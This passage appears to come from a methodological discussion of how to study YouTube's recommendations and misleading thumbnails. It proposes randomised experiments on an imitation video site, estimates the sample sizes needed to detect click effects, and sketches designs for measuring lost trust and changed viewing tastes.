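In this example, following recommendations narrowed viewing. Both accounts watched 60 videos, so the number watched can't explain the difference. Comparing accounts based on different people would also show whether recommendations led them all to the same videos. Finer labels would be better than YouTube's categories, which are so broad that someone who went from ten kinds of gaming video to one would look unchanged. The sample would also need more ordinary viewers, because three-quarters of the histories came from people who watched a lot of far-right news.

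### Testing thumbnails on an imitation site

On a site like the one Liu and colleagues built, researchers could give each video an honest thumbnail and a misleading one, and randomly choose which one each participant sees. Any difference in clicks or watch time would come from the thumbnail, since the video would be the same.

The site would have to drop the rule that people watch at least 30 seconds, because leaving early is one of the main ways viewers punish clickbait. Participants would need to be free to stop at any time for the same pay. After each video, researchers could ask them whether it matched its thumbnail and whether they were glad they had watched it.

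An effect on clicks would be much easier to detect than an effect on political opinions. With four options, an average thumbnail gets 25% of choices. If misleading thumbnails raise clicks by 14%, a claim cited by Naveed and colleagues, that share would rise to 28.5%. Detecting this increase would take around 2,500 choices in each group, or about 630 people per group making four choices each. The real number would be somewhat higher because choices made by the same person are correlated, but each of Liu and colleagues' first three experiments had more than 1,600 participants.

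Measuring lost trust would still take much longer. Some channels could use misleading thumbnails while others used honest ones, and then all of them could switch to honest thumbnails. Any remaining difference in clicks would come from the channels' reputations.

A similar design could test whether narrow recommendations change people's tastes. For several weeks, one group would get recommendations on a few topics while another got a wide mixture. Both would then get the same mixture. If the first group still chose fewer topics than the second, its tastes or habits had probably changed.

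Neither adaptation would capture how creators respond. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments kept the supply of videos largely fixed. A site with a few thousand participants would be too small to give YouTube's creators a reason to change their thumbnails.
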